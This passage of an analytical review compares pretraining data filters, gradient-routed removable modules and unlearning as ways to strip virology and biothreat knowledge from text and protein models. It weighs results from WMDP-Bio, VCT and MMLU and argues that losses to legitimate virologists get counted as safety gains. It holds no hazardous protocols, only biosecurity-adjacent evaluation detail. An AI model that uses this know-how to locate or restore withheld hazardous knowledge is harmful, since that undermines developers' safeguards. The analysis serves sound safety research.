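| Method | General topics | Adjacent fields | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 1.10 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Selective gradient masking | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Strict filter | 1.15 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

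For general topics, the paper puts the penalty for gradient masking at 5% in one place and 6% in another. If β were 0.046 here too, the penalty would raise the loss only about 0.2% above the baseline's. On the adjacent fields, the loss would be about 0.3% higher with the weak filter, 2% higher with gradient masking and 5% higher with the strict filter.

Both filtered models did better than the baseline on general topics because they were trained on more text about other subjects in place of the removed biology. For the weak filter, this explains only part of the gain. Removing 3.7% of the text leaves room for about 4% more training on other subjects, but the model improved as if it had received 10% more compute. The rest might come from errors in the fitted curve, or from the small model's limited capacity, since not learning biology leaves more room for subjects such as history.

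The strict filter did poorly on adjacent fields because it removed the articles on those fields. The weak filter removed no article that the classifier had labelled as medicine, chemistry or environment, but the model still got worse at predicting such articles, by 7% in compute terms. Some of what a model needs to understand a medical article is in the biology articles. Even a filter with perfect precision would therefore make the model worse at adjacent fields, and Shilov and colleagues expect the loss to be larger with a filter that caught all the biology.

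The paper concludes that gradient masking gives the better trade-off, because at any given loss on adjacent text the masked model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model. That is correct under the paper's definition, but the comparison uses filtered models from partway through training, and a developer would release the finished one. The finished weak-filter model kept most of its knowledge of adjacent fields and had already lost 95% of its biology knowledge, measured in compute. Gradient masking removed the last few points of biology, but it also removed 31 more points in the adjacent fields. Some of that difference comes from the method's general inefficiency, which also appears in the first column. The rest probably comes from the reserved weights absorbing medicine and chemistry, because both methods used the same labels.

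In this experiment, the weak filter looks like the better choice for a developer worried about collateral damage. Shilov and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the results might suggest filtering is practical in this setting. But they add that much larger models may learn a good deal from the few documents a filter misses. If so, gradient masking should be compared with the strict filter, which did about twice as badly on adjacent fields.

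### Four removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) brought the idea closer to practical use in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), added four small groups of neurons, or modules, to every layer of a model. There was one module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the main block of neurons beside it.

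When the model trained on virology papers, the virology module learned from all of them, and the shared part of the network learned from about half. Letting the shared part learn from a larger share preserves more of the model's ordinary ability after removal, but also leaves the model more useful to people the developer wants to keep out. In a preliminary test on children's stories sorted by topic, Roland and colleagues varied that share from none to all. The compute ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on ordinary stories, but it also rose from 0.69 to 0.89 on the topics they were trying to remove.

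The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of "core" text and about 40 million tokens from each of the four domains. For comparison, the team trained five filtered models, one on core text alone and four on core text plus a single domain.

Roland and colleagues calculate the compute ratio a little differently from Shilov and colleagues. They compare each finished model with earlier points in the baseline's training. If the baseline trained for 20,000 steps and reached the tested model's loss at step 12,000, the ratio is 0.6. Ratios from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

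- **Core text:** the filtered models averaged 0.99, and GRAM stayed at about 1 whichever module was on.
- **Virology, with its module on:** GRAM reached about 0.98, almost the level of a model trained on everything.
- **Removed domains:** deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, according to a chart without exact figures. In a single smaller run with 200 million parameters, the ratio on removed domains was 0.69, with 0.99 on core text.

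Roland and colleagues think that small models improve at predicting specialist text mostly by getting better at language in general, which they can learn from any text. This may partly explain why the ratio is as high as 0.69 even after the developer has removed the knowledge. The baseline had also seen little virology, since each domain made up only 0.25% of the corpus. These models therefore had few specialist facts to lose, which also limits what we can conclude from the high scores on retained text.

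### Half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 400 million parameters after hiding the labels on half the training text. The filter treated unlabelled text as core text, so it let through half of what it should have removed. GRAM trained all its modules on the unlabelled text and relied on absorption to sort it.

| Method | Labels | Core text | Removed domains |
|---|---|---|---|
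| GRAM | Half | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filter | Half | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Filter | All | 0.92 | not stated |

GRAM removed much more than the filter did, but lowered performance on core text by three points. Oddly, in the last row, where every label was in place, the filter removed only 1% of the text, yet performance on core text fell to 0.92. Roland and colleagues attribute this to transfer, meaning that papers on virology or cybersecurity also help a model with other text. If they are right, thorough filtering reduces even general ability, and leaving some specialist text in the corpus avoids most of that loss. But the filtered models with 800 million parameters averaged 0.99, and most of those had also been trained without three of the four domains. I would be wary of relying much on the 0.92 figure until someone reproduces it.

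The team removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly, such as long reviews that contain hazardous passages. If it misses every document of one kind, the reserved weights get no labelled examples of that kind to start from, and absorption may fail on the very documents the developer needs it to handle. In a shorter account of the work, Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

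### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

In the last experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training text in proportion, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens. At every size, both filtering and GRAM kept performance on core text and the retained domain close to the baseline. The ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew, so removal became more effective relative to a full model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

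GRAM's score on the retained domain jumped at 5 billion parameters, but the team had changed how its code combined gradients at that size and doesn't attribute the jump to scale. The team also did only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

Apart from the Deep Ignorance models, these are the largest matched comparisons of this kind so far, with models of up to 5 billion parameters. In the reported comparison, the developer removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp but kept virology. The shorter account describes larger models falling further behind on virology after its removal, but the paper reports only the configuration in which virology stayed. The results suggest that a model can lose nuclear physics and still be useful to a virologist, but they don't show how removing virology would affect its usefulness to an immunologist at any of these sizes.

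The other difficulty is the make-up of the core text, which was 83% educational web pages, 15% code and 1% general papers from arXiv, a site that mostly hosts physics, mathematics and computer science. Roland and colleagues did not separately test immunology, molecular biology or medicine. Some of the web pages must cover these subjects, but a loss there would not show up in the average.

A compute ratio of 0.99 on core text is compatible with almost no damage to adjacent biology or with a great deal. Suppose that adjacent biology makes up 1% of the core text, and that removing virology raises the loss on that biology by 5%. With β at 0.046, the formula gives a compute ratio of about 0.35 on adjacent biology, which is roughly what the strict filter did to adjacent fields in the Wikipedia models. The average loss on core text would rise by only 0.05%, for a ratio of 0.99. The team could measure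 the damage with little compute by running the finished models on a few thousand immunology papers, with the virology module on and then off.

### What vetted users could keep

A removable module lets the developer withhold knowledge from some users without withholding it from all of them. Filtering the training data takes the same knowledge away from a vaccine laboratory as from an anonymous user. With GRAM, the developer can leave the virology module on for the laboratory and delete it for everyone else, and the laboratory gets a model about as good at virology as one trained on the full corpus. The classifier's mistakes also become less serious for vetted users. If it wrongly labelled half of immunology as virology, most of that knowledge would be in the module, so vetted users would still have access to it.

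Filtering needs a separate training run for each version of a model, but Roland and colleagues got the equivalent of five filtered models for the compute of one. Their four modules work in any combination, which makes sixteen versions, and switching on all four did not reduce performance in virology. They could also turn a module up gradually, so a developer might give partial access to users it partly trusts.

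Developers can also make knowledge removable without gradient routing. The team trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and then trained a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) on the virology that had been filtered out. With the adapter, the model scored about 0.95 on virology, close to GRAM's 0.98. A developer that already filters could therefore offer vetted laboratories an adapter without changing how it pretrains its models. The adapters interfered with one another when the team combined them, and they did no better than filtering when labels were missing, but neither problem matters much to a developer that only wants to restore virology knowledge for virologists.

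How much knowledge vetted users keep depends on how strictly the developer separates it. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the version that removed biology most thoroughly was poor at biology even before removal, with a compute penalty of 85%, because the few weights reserved for biology had to learn the whole subject almost alone. A looser version had a penalty of 30% before removal, and removal still raised it to 88%. Its penalty on adjacent fields was only 3%, but this was measured before removal, so it applies to the model vetted users would have, not the public one.

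People without access to the module still lose all the knowledge in it, and they may be worse off than they would be with a filter. A developer who knows that serious researchers can apply for access has less reason to draw the boundary narrowly. A hospital doctor or an immunologist who would never think of applying for a virology licence could end up with a weaker model than a careful filter would have given them. People who download open weights would get only the version without the module, unless the developer released the module too, and then no one could control its use.

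GRAM is still a proposal with encouraging small-scale results. Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predict text, and they don't yet know whether the separation survives post-training. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and says it is not sure it ever will.

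## Protein and genome models trained without viruses

When filtering makes a text model worse at biology, it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from documents removed by mistake and how much from losing knowledge that harmless biology shares with the filtered subject. Models trained on protein or DNA sequences largely avoid mistaken removals, because public databases record which organism a sequence comes from, so developers can remove nearly all viruses without a classifier. In the most careful experiment of this kind, removing every viral protein from the training data had almost no effect on how well models predicted other proteins. It made them worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations, and vaccine researchers also need those predictions.

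### Filling in missing amino acids

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write it as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 common amino acids. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* explains that the model is trained to predict letters that have been hidden. Evolution mostly keeps changes that leave a protein working, so a model that predicts the letters well has learned something about how proteins fold and what they do.

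Researchers can use such a model to estimate the effect of a mutation. They hide one position and compare the probabilities the model gives to the new and the original amino acid there:

score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

A very negative score suggests that the mutation would damage the protein. Researchers can check the scores against laboratory measurements, which exist for thousands of mutations in some proteins. The usual measure of agreement is rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and the laboratory put the mutations in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

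### ESM3-open and Evo 2

EvolutionaryScale, which developed the ESM3 protein models, filtered the training data of the public version, ESM3-open. It removed sequences unique to viruses, proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and anything that closely resembled either group. The removed sequences numbered 10.6 million, well under 1% of the data. The company also deleted 14% of the keywords that users can give the model to describe the protein they want, because those keywords were associated with viruses or toxins.

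*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) compared ESM3-open with an unfiltered model trained with the same amount of compute. On viral proteins, the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects was 0.28 for the unfiltered model and 0.17 for ESM3-open. A fixed table of how often one amino acid replaces another in nature does about as well as ESM3-open, with no knowledge of the particular protein. On non-viral proteins, the correlation was 0.46 for the unfiltered model and 0.45 for ESM3-open. The accuracy of predicted three-dimensional structures for viral proteins fell less, from 0.60 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

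Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, is trained on DNA and has up to 40 billion parameters. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues found no correlation between the model's predictions and the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses. They took this as a sign that the filter had worked. That is likely, but they did not compare Evo 2 with an unfiltered model, which might also have done badly.

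Evo 2 kept some ability close to the boundary of the data excluded from its training. According to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, researchers used it as one of several tools to design bacteriophage genomes, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory. This ability is worth keeping because bacteriophages can be used against bacterial infections.

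### Four filters, each inside the next

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and other institutions published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models from scratch with the design of ESM-2, an earlier and widely used ESM model. The models had 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million or 3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens. At each size, the team trained an unfiltered baseline and up to four filtered models. Each filter removed everything the narrower ones did, and more.

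| What the filter removed | Sequences | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

At 3 billion parameters, the team trained only the baseline and the two widest filters.

The models had three tasks. The first was to predict hidden amino acids in 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins kept out of training. The second was to rank mutations by their effect, using laboratory data on 31 viral and 186 non-viral proteins. The third, contact prediction, was to work out which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds.

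The team measured the first task by loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Guessing evenly among 20 amino acids gives a loss of 3.0 nats. The unfiltered model with 650 million parameters had a loss of 1.97 on non-viral proteins, about the same as guessing evenly among seven amino acids. Its loss on viral proteins was 2.19, about the same as guessing among nine.

### Testing for the absence of a cost

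On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by no more than 0.008 nats at any size. Most of the experiments with text models reported only that they found no significant drop in performance, but Maiwald and colleagues also ran an equivalence test.

An ordinary significance test assumes that filtering has no effect unless the data clearly contradict it, so a short or noisy exam can easily miss a real loss. An equivalence test starts by assuming that there is a difference at least as large as some margin δ, and the researcher needs data good enough to reject that. If d is the measured difference and SE its standard error, both of these have to exceed about 1.64 at the usual 5% level:

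(δ − d) / SE  and  (δ + d) / SE

Suppose a filtered model scores one point lower than its baseline on two invented exams, and the developer wants to rule out a difference of three points.

| Exam | Measured drop | Standard error | Ordinary test | Equivalence within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 2.0 | Not significant | Not shown |
| Long | 1.0 | 0.3 | Significant | Shown |

The short exam's result sounds better, but it is compatible with a loss of more than four points. The long exam's result is more useful to someone deciding whether to filter, because it shows a small loss and rules out a large one. A developer can get "no significant drop" by testing carelessly, but careless testing makes equivalence harder to show.

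The study set the margin at 0.02 nats, which means giving the right amino acid about 2% less probability. It ruled out larger differences, with p-values below 3 × 10⁻¹².

The margin of 0.02 nats looks larger when converted into compute. The original ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters trained for 500,000 steps and reached a non-viral loss of 1.93, compared with 1.97 for the team's own unfiltered baseline after 150,000 steps. If the loss falls by the same amount each time training doubles, 0.02 nats is worth over 40% of the training steps. The conversion is rough because the two models' training data differed somewhat. The measured differences were much smaller than the margin. On a larger set of about 246,000 non-viral proteins, the widest filter raised the 650-million-parameter model's loss by 0.002 nats, worth perhaps 6% of its training, and the model trained without viruses did very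 slightly better than the baseline.

Filtering also made little difference to non-viral performance on the other two tasks. It changed the mutation correlation by less than 0.009 at every model size. Contact prediction improved by 0.6 percentage points at 3 billion parameters, but I would not give that gain much weight, because the team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and at 650 million parameters the four filters changed the same score by between −0.57 and +0.73 points. The p-values account for the choice of test proteins but not for variation between training runs.

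The average could also easily hide worse predictions for one group of harmless proteins. More than 80% of the proteins that the widest filter removed were not viral. These 1.9 million proteins came from other organisms and only resembled viral ones, so they are the closest thing here to adjacent knowledge. They make up about 4% of non-viral proteins, so if the filtered model's loss on such proteins rose by 0.1 nats, the average over all non-viral proteins would rise by only 0.004 nats, well inside the margin. The equivalence test is good evidence that filtering did not harm non-viral prediction in general, but it can't rule out substantially worse predictions for the nearest relatives of the removed proteins.

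### Larger models had more to lose

The losses on viral proteins were clear and grew with each increase in size. The table shows the effect of removing all viruses, and its last column shows the further increase in loss from also removing similar proteins.

| Parameters | Increase in viral loss (nats) | Change in viral mutation correlation | Further increase in loss with similar proteins removed |
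|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | 0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | 0.086 |

The changes in mutation correlation were statistically significant only for the two largest models. Contact prediction on viral proteins also got worse, by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and 2.8 at 3 billion.

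The filtered models improved on viruses as they grew, but more slowly than the baselines. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, the filtered model's gain was 99% of the unfiltered model's (95% confidence interval 96% to 103%). The viral estimate is much less certain (13% to 60%) because there were only 31 viral proteins to test.

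Longer training also widened the gap in viral loss between the baseline and the model trained without viruses. At 650 million parameters, the gap grew from 0.038 nats after 25,000 steps to 0.107 after 150,000, measured on a separate set of proteins. The original ESM-2 trained for more than three times as long, so these experiments probably underestimate how much a filter would worsen a fully trained model's predictions for viral proteins.

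In the 3-billion-parameter model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in loss among viral families with enough test proteins to judge. On the mutation task, the correlation for six retroviral proteins fell by an average of 0.342. These six accounted for about half of the total drop across all 31 viral proteins. The average drop was only about 0.07 for the other 25 proteins and 0.018 for nine proteins from the influenza family.

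The unfiltered models were much better at retroviruses than at any other family, so filtering could remove more of their ability there. The loss on influenza may have been small only because these models had learned little about influenza, so it doesn't show that filtering would spare influenza research in general.

### What vaccine and surveillance teams lose

Maiwald and colleagues treat all viral proteins as the forget domain, so they count a fall of 0.124 as the filter working. But predicting viral mutations is also ordinary public-health work, so only part of the fall is a safety gain, as with a lower WMDP-Bio score. A vaccine designer wants to know which parts of a viral protein can't change much without disabling the virus, and a surveillance team wants to know which new variants to test first. EvolutionaryScale lists a covid early warning system among the uses of its earlier models.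 Shakhnovich and Esvelt, in a review of protein language models, say the same methods speed up vaccine discovery and create dual-use risks.

In the 650-million-parameter model, filtering out all viruses mostly removed knowledge of human viruses that are on none of the biosecurity control lists the team used. These unlisted viruses accounted for 82% of the increase in loss on viral proteins, while the listed pathogens, including influenza A, accounted for less than 6%. The unlisted viruses had more test proteins, but their loss per protein was also about five times as large as that of the listed pathogens other than influenza.

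Narrower filters would do less harm to legitimate research. Removing only the families that infect humans took out 0.11% of the corpus and raised the average loss on viruses by 0.102 nats at 650 million parameters. The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences and raised that loss by 0.161 nats. Under the narrower filters, the increase was also mostly confined to the removed families, so a scientist working on plant viruses would lose almost nothing. The team did not test a filter that removed only the listed pathogens, which would have been the most useful one for judging how small the harm to legitimate research can be.

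Filtering would also harm some uses less than others. In the two largest models, it hurt predictions of how well a mutated virus functions more than predictions of whether the mutated protein stays stable. Vaccine makers need viral proteins to hold their shape, and a model can presumably learn much about stability from non-viral proteins. But the difference is tentative because the main benchmark has only six viral stability datasets.

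For now, leaving viruses out of training hinders legitimate research only to a limited extent, because these models were never very good at viruses. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* compared 41 viral and 33 cellular datasets and found that ESM-2 did systematically worse on the viral ones, even with part of the laboratory data to learn from. A newer ESM model did worse still. Virologists can also use an older statistical method that compares a protein with its known relatives, which beat even the unfiltered ESM3 model on viral proteins in Hayes and colleagues' tests. Later training can also restore a filtered model's ability to work with viruses, for a vaccine laboratory or anyone else. Filtering would hinder research more if unfiltered models became the best tool for this work.

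### What carries over to text

The effect of filtering probably grows with model size in language models too, since token filtering and GRAM both removed more ability, relative to the baseline, from larger models. The finding that non-viral ability stays intact is less likely to carry over to language models.

One reason is that database entries label which proteins come from viruses, and those labels are nearly always right. Prose has no such labels, so Chen and colleagues had to rely on a classifier, and many documents mix harmless and hazardous topics. The protein experiments therefore come close to showing how much useful ability a model loses when a filter makes no mistakes. A text filter's mistakes would add to that loss. Even accurate labels show only where a protein comes from, not whether knowing about it is dangerous, which is the harder question for a text filter too.

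The other reason is how much a model can learn about one subject from material on another. Viral proteins were under 1% of the corpus, and the models evidently learned little from them that was needed for other proteins. Virology papers, by contrast, explain how cells take in particles, how antibodies form and how to run common laboratory tests, all of which an immunologist also needs. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, removing only the articles labelled as biology made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

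In the protein models, transfer did occur in the opposite direction, from harmless proteins to viral ones. At 3 billion parameters, removing harmless proteins that resembled viral ones along with the viruses increased the loss on viral proteins 1.5 times as much as removing the viruses alone. If text behaves the same way, a language model could learn part of the forget domain from ordinary papers in neighbouring fields, and a developer who wanted to prevent that would have to remove those papers too.

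## Legitimate virology inside the tests of threat knowledge

Experiments on text, like those on proteins, can count a loss to legitimate users as a success for the filter. The problem is harder to see in text because it comes from the test questions. Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues both judged their filters by WMDP questions, and many of WMDP's biology questions cover virology that people use in ordinary research and medicine.

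### How experts wrote WMDP-Bio

Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on WMDP. Academics and technical consultants first described how someone might prepare a biological attack, from choosing an agent to releasing it. They then wrote four-option questions on what that person might need to know, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 are about biology.

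| Category | Questions | Who else uses the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use virology | 228 | Virologists, diagnostic laboratories |
| Viral vector research | 228 | Gene therapists, some vaccine makers |
| Research on enhanced pathogens | 233 | Surveillance teams, biosafety reviewers |
| Bioweapons and bioterrorism; reverse genetics and easy editing | 449 together | Historians and arms-control staff; vaccine developers |
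| Expanding access to pathogens | 135 | Few people outside biosecurity |

The last column is a rough judgement and not part of the benchmark.

An exam made of dangerous questions would be a guide for attackers, so Li and colleagues looked for knowledge close to the dangerous kind. They sorted biology into three levels: general biology, such as what mitochondria do, which a model should keep; expert-level virology; and instructions for making a weapon, which a model should never have. They drew the questions from the middle level. Each question covers a precursor, neighbour or component of the hazardous knowledge. Two more experts checked every biology question for sensitive content, and outside lawyers helped check the set against US export rules.

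Some of the questions are harmless by ordinary standards. One example that O'Brien and colleagues print is about which viral vector (a virus used to deliver genes) can carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Anyone planning a gene therapy has to settle that question early. Other questions are about laboratory tests that measure particular characteristics of a virus, which diagnostic laboratories also need to know about.

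Li and colleagues knew this. They mostly left defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, out of their test because removing it from a model could hurt well-meaning users. They included viral vectors despite the benefits for gene therapy, because they thought giving the general public access to this information would have little value and could do harm. They may be right about the general public, but they were judging the loss to be acceptable, and gene therapists would still bear it.

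### How one score can hide two different filters

Suppose a threat test has 100 questions. Thirty are useful mainly to attackers, and any virology student should be able to answer the other 70. A developer tries two filters on the same corpus and counts the correct answers.

| Model | Attackers' questions (30) | Students' questions (70) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 18 | 42 | 60 |
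| Filter A | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| Filter B | 12 | 28 | 40 |

Filter A removed most of the attackers' knowledge and about an eighth of the students'. Filter B removed a third of each. A developer who publishes only the total would report the same 20-point safety gain for both filters. That gain would include the answers that students lost, 5 under Filter A and 14 under Filter B, and the developer would report none of them as losses to legitimate biology.

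In general, if h is the share of questions that are useful mainly to attackers:

fall in total score = h × (fall on attackers' questions) + (1 − h) × (fall on students' questions)

An experiment that reports only the left-hand side of the equation leaves three unknowns on the right. For WMDP-Bio, even h is a matter of opinion. The 135 questions on expanding access, 11% of the test, are the clearest candidates for the attackers' group. The 228 on viral vectors, 18% of the test, have the most obvious medical use. O'Brien and colleagues' Strong Filter lowered the score on the full test by 13 points. If we assume that the fall was spread evenly over the questions, about 2.3 of those points came from lost knowledge of viral vectors.

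The split is also too neat, because an attacker and a student may need the same fact. When a filtered model can no longer answer a question about such a fact, developers currently count that only as a safety gain. They should also count it as a loss to legitimate biology.

### Removing the same knowledge after training

The best evidence that this matters comes from Li and colleagues, who created the benchmark. They tried to make three finished models unlearn the knowledge that WMDP tests. Their method, RMU, trains a model further so that its internal activity is distorted when it processes threat-related papers but stays the same when it processes Wikipedia articles. They applied the method to cybersecurity at the same time. They then tested the models on MMLU, focusing on the subjects closest to the removed ones. The table shows accuracy before and after unlearning, in per cent.

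| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU virology | MMLU college biology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Zephyr and Yi fell to the level of guessing on virology, and Mixtral lost 63% of its margin over guessing. On college biology, the three models lost only 2% to 11% of their margins. Li and colleagues concluded that the method "unlearns too much" because it had removed introductory virology.

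They had collected general biology papers so that the method could protect that knowledge, but they used Wikipedia instead because removal worked better when the protected text was quite different from the threat papers. With similar text, the model risked relearning what they were trying to remove. They gave up some protection for the harmless biology closest to the threat material to get more thorough removal.

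A data filter would probably do less damage to introductory virology. RMU disrupts the model's handling of anything that resembles a threat paper, whereas a filtered model can still learn from all the virology that the filter leaves in. The size of these losses therefore doesn't apply to filtering, but the scores show that broad tests can hide a severe loss in one subject. If Li and colleagues had reported only college biology and the MMLU average, RMU would have appeared to lower scores by a few points at most, even for the two models that had lost all measurable knowledge of virology.

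MMLU's virology exam is not a very good test either. GPT-4, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 93.9% on college biology but only 58.2% on virology. Virology is unlikely to be that much harder for it, so some of the questions are probably faulty. The exam can still show when a model has been reduced to guessing, but it could easily miss a modest loss of knowledge.

### Where each experiment counts virology

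Li and colleagues treated MMLU's virology questions as knowledge a model should keep. The filtering experiments drew the line in other places.

| Team | Virology | Medical genetics | School and college biology | How a large fall in virology would appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Keep | In the MMLU average only | Keep (college level) | As a cost |
| Chen and colleagues | In the MMLU average, otherwise not stated | In the MMLU average, otherwise not stated | Keep, pooled with chemistry | Hardly at all |
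| O'Brien and colleagues | In neither the biology score nor the non-biology score | In neither score | Keep | Hardly at all |
| Rathi and Radford | Remove | Remove | Keep | As a success |

Rathi and Radford were trying to remove medicine, so they wanted virology performance to fall. They did not count virology as part of biology, so the small biology loss they found may not predict the loss from a threat filter.

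O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of both parts of their MMLU results because these subjects overlap so much with WMDP-Bio. This makes sense if the aim is to find out whether filtering damaged unrelated knowledge, but it means that textbook virology counts only towards the overall MMLU score, where a fall in one subject barely shows. So much overlap also means that WMDP-Bio, a test of threat knowledge, must contain a good deal of standard virology.

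It is unclear how the classification affects Chen and colleagues' results, because they describe their closest harmless test as MMLU's chemistry and biology questions without listing the subjects. If the subjects include virology, the lack of a significant drop is somewhat more reassuring, though the chemistry and general biology questions would still dilute any loss in virology.

These choices can change the reported loss even when the model stays the same. Suppose a filtered model loses 20 points in virology, 10 in medical genetics and 2 in each of the two biology subjects. Under Li and colleagues' scheme, its developer would report a serious loss in virology. Under O'Brien and colleagues' scheme, it would report a 2-point loss in biology and none elsewhere. Under Rathi and Radford's, it would report a 2-point loss in biology and a success in virology.

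Anyone with a suitable computer could compare the baseline and filtered Deep Ignorance models on MMLU's virology questions, because the models are public and the usual software for running MMLU scores each subject separately.

### A filter and an exam from the same papers

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP's own collection of threat-related papers to build their blocklist and classifier. Li and colleagues gathered the papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and included those the question writers had worked from. The filter therefore flags text that resembles the exam's sources, and the exam then measures whether the model has failed to learn what those sources contain.

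This is a fair test of whether filtering can remove a chosen body of knowledge, which was the team's main question, but not of whether they chose the right one. Suppose the collection contained a thousand papers on routine vaccine production, and some of the questions came from them. The filter would learn to remove text about vaccine production, the model would fail those questions, and the safety result would look better because those papers were included by mistake.

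The blocklist suggests that the definition was this broad in places. A term was added only if Llama 3.3 70B classified the term, on its own, as relevant to biological risk. The published sample of terms that passed includes "inactivated vaccine", "virological surveillance" and elvitegravir, a drug for treating HIV. A document was flagged if it contained at least two blocklisted terms, which a paper on HIV treatment or vaccine trials could easily do.

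The filter and the exam were less closely connected in Anthropic's experiment. Chen and colleagues used the same two exams, WMDP and MMLU, to compare classifiers and to test the trained models. If a classifier treated ordinary virology as harmful, the mistake would probably have gone unnoticed at both stages unless the MMLU questions happened to cover that material.

### Everyday laboratory work as a warning sign

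The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has a different origin, but its scores can also be read in two ways. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of nearly six years of research experience contributed more than 500 questions from their own experiments. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the cause or the next step.

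The questions are hard because people learn this material from colleagues, and it seldom appears in textbooks. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in SecureBio's testing and outperformed every expert who had taken the test.

SecureBio describes the techniques in the test as standard methods "used daily for beneficial research", but it treats the ability to give expert help with them as dual-use because the same help would serve someone working on a dangerous virus. Developers also use the scores as a measure of dual-use knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the VCT as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge", while noting that it does not measure the ability to carry out an attack.

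SecureBio asked some of the virologists who wrote the questions whether a model that did this well would make them more productive in the laboratory. Almost all expected large gains, although none of them was using language models at work at the time. If a filter lowered a model's VCT score by ten points, its developer could report lower risk, but these virologists would have a worse assistant. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on VCT questions to assess risk, but the results are also some of the best evidence that the model remained useful to virologists after filtering.

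SecureBio has since built BioTIER, a benchmark in which experts sorted 542 prompts into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. SecureBio intends it to inform decisions about pretraining data as well as refusals. The published results concern what a model is willing to answer, so they don't measure how filtering affects its knowledge. But a developer could test that by scoring the correctness of a filtered model's answers and its baseline's answers on each set separately. This would separate the loss of threat knowledge from the loss of legitimate knowledge, which a single WMDP-Bio or VCT score combines.

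### Paying for a safety margin

Proxies are well justified because a public exam can't contain the questions that matter most. Outsiders can't use the existing private exams to compare filters, and Li and colleagues created WMDP partly to fill that gap. They also found that removing the WMDP knowledge lowered scores on a private set of more hazardous biology questions. This supports using WMDP-Bio as a safety test, but it is weaker evidence about selectivity, because a model that can no longer handle introductory virology would presumably fail the private questions too.

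A developer may also want to remove more than the most dangerous information, because filters miss documents and a capable model may be able to work out a missing step from related facts. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, while a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Such a test suits a developer who wants to be sure that a model is safe, and it works because its questions cover a wide range of knowledge related to the hazard.

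The margin still has a drawback, because the wider the area, the more of it consists of knowledge that virologists, vaccine developers and gene therapists legitimately need. A developer may decide that the extra safety is worth losing this knowledge, but can't decide sensibly while the loss is counted only as a benefit. Li and colleagues implicitly accept that some users lose out, since they suggest giving approved users, such as virology researchers, a model with its knowledge intact.

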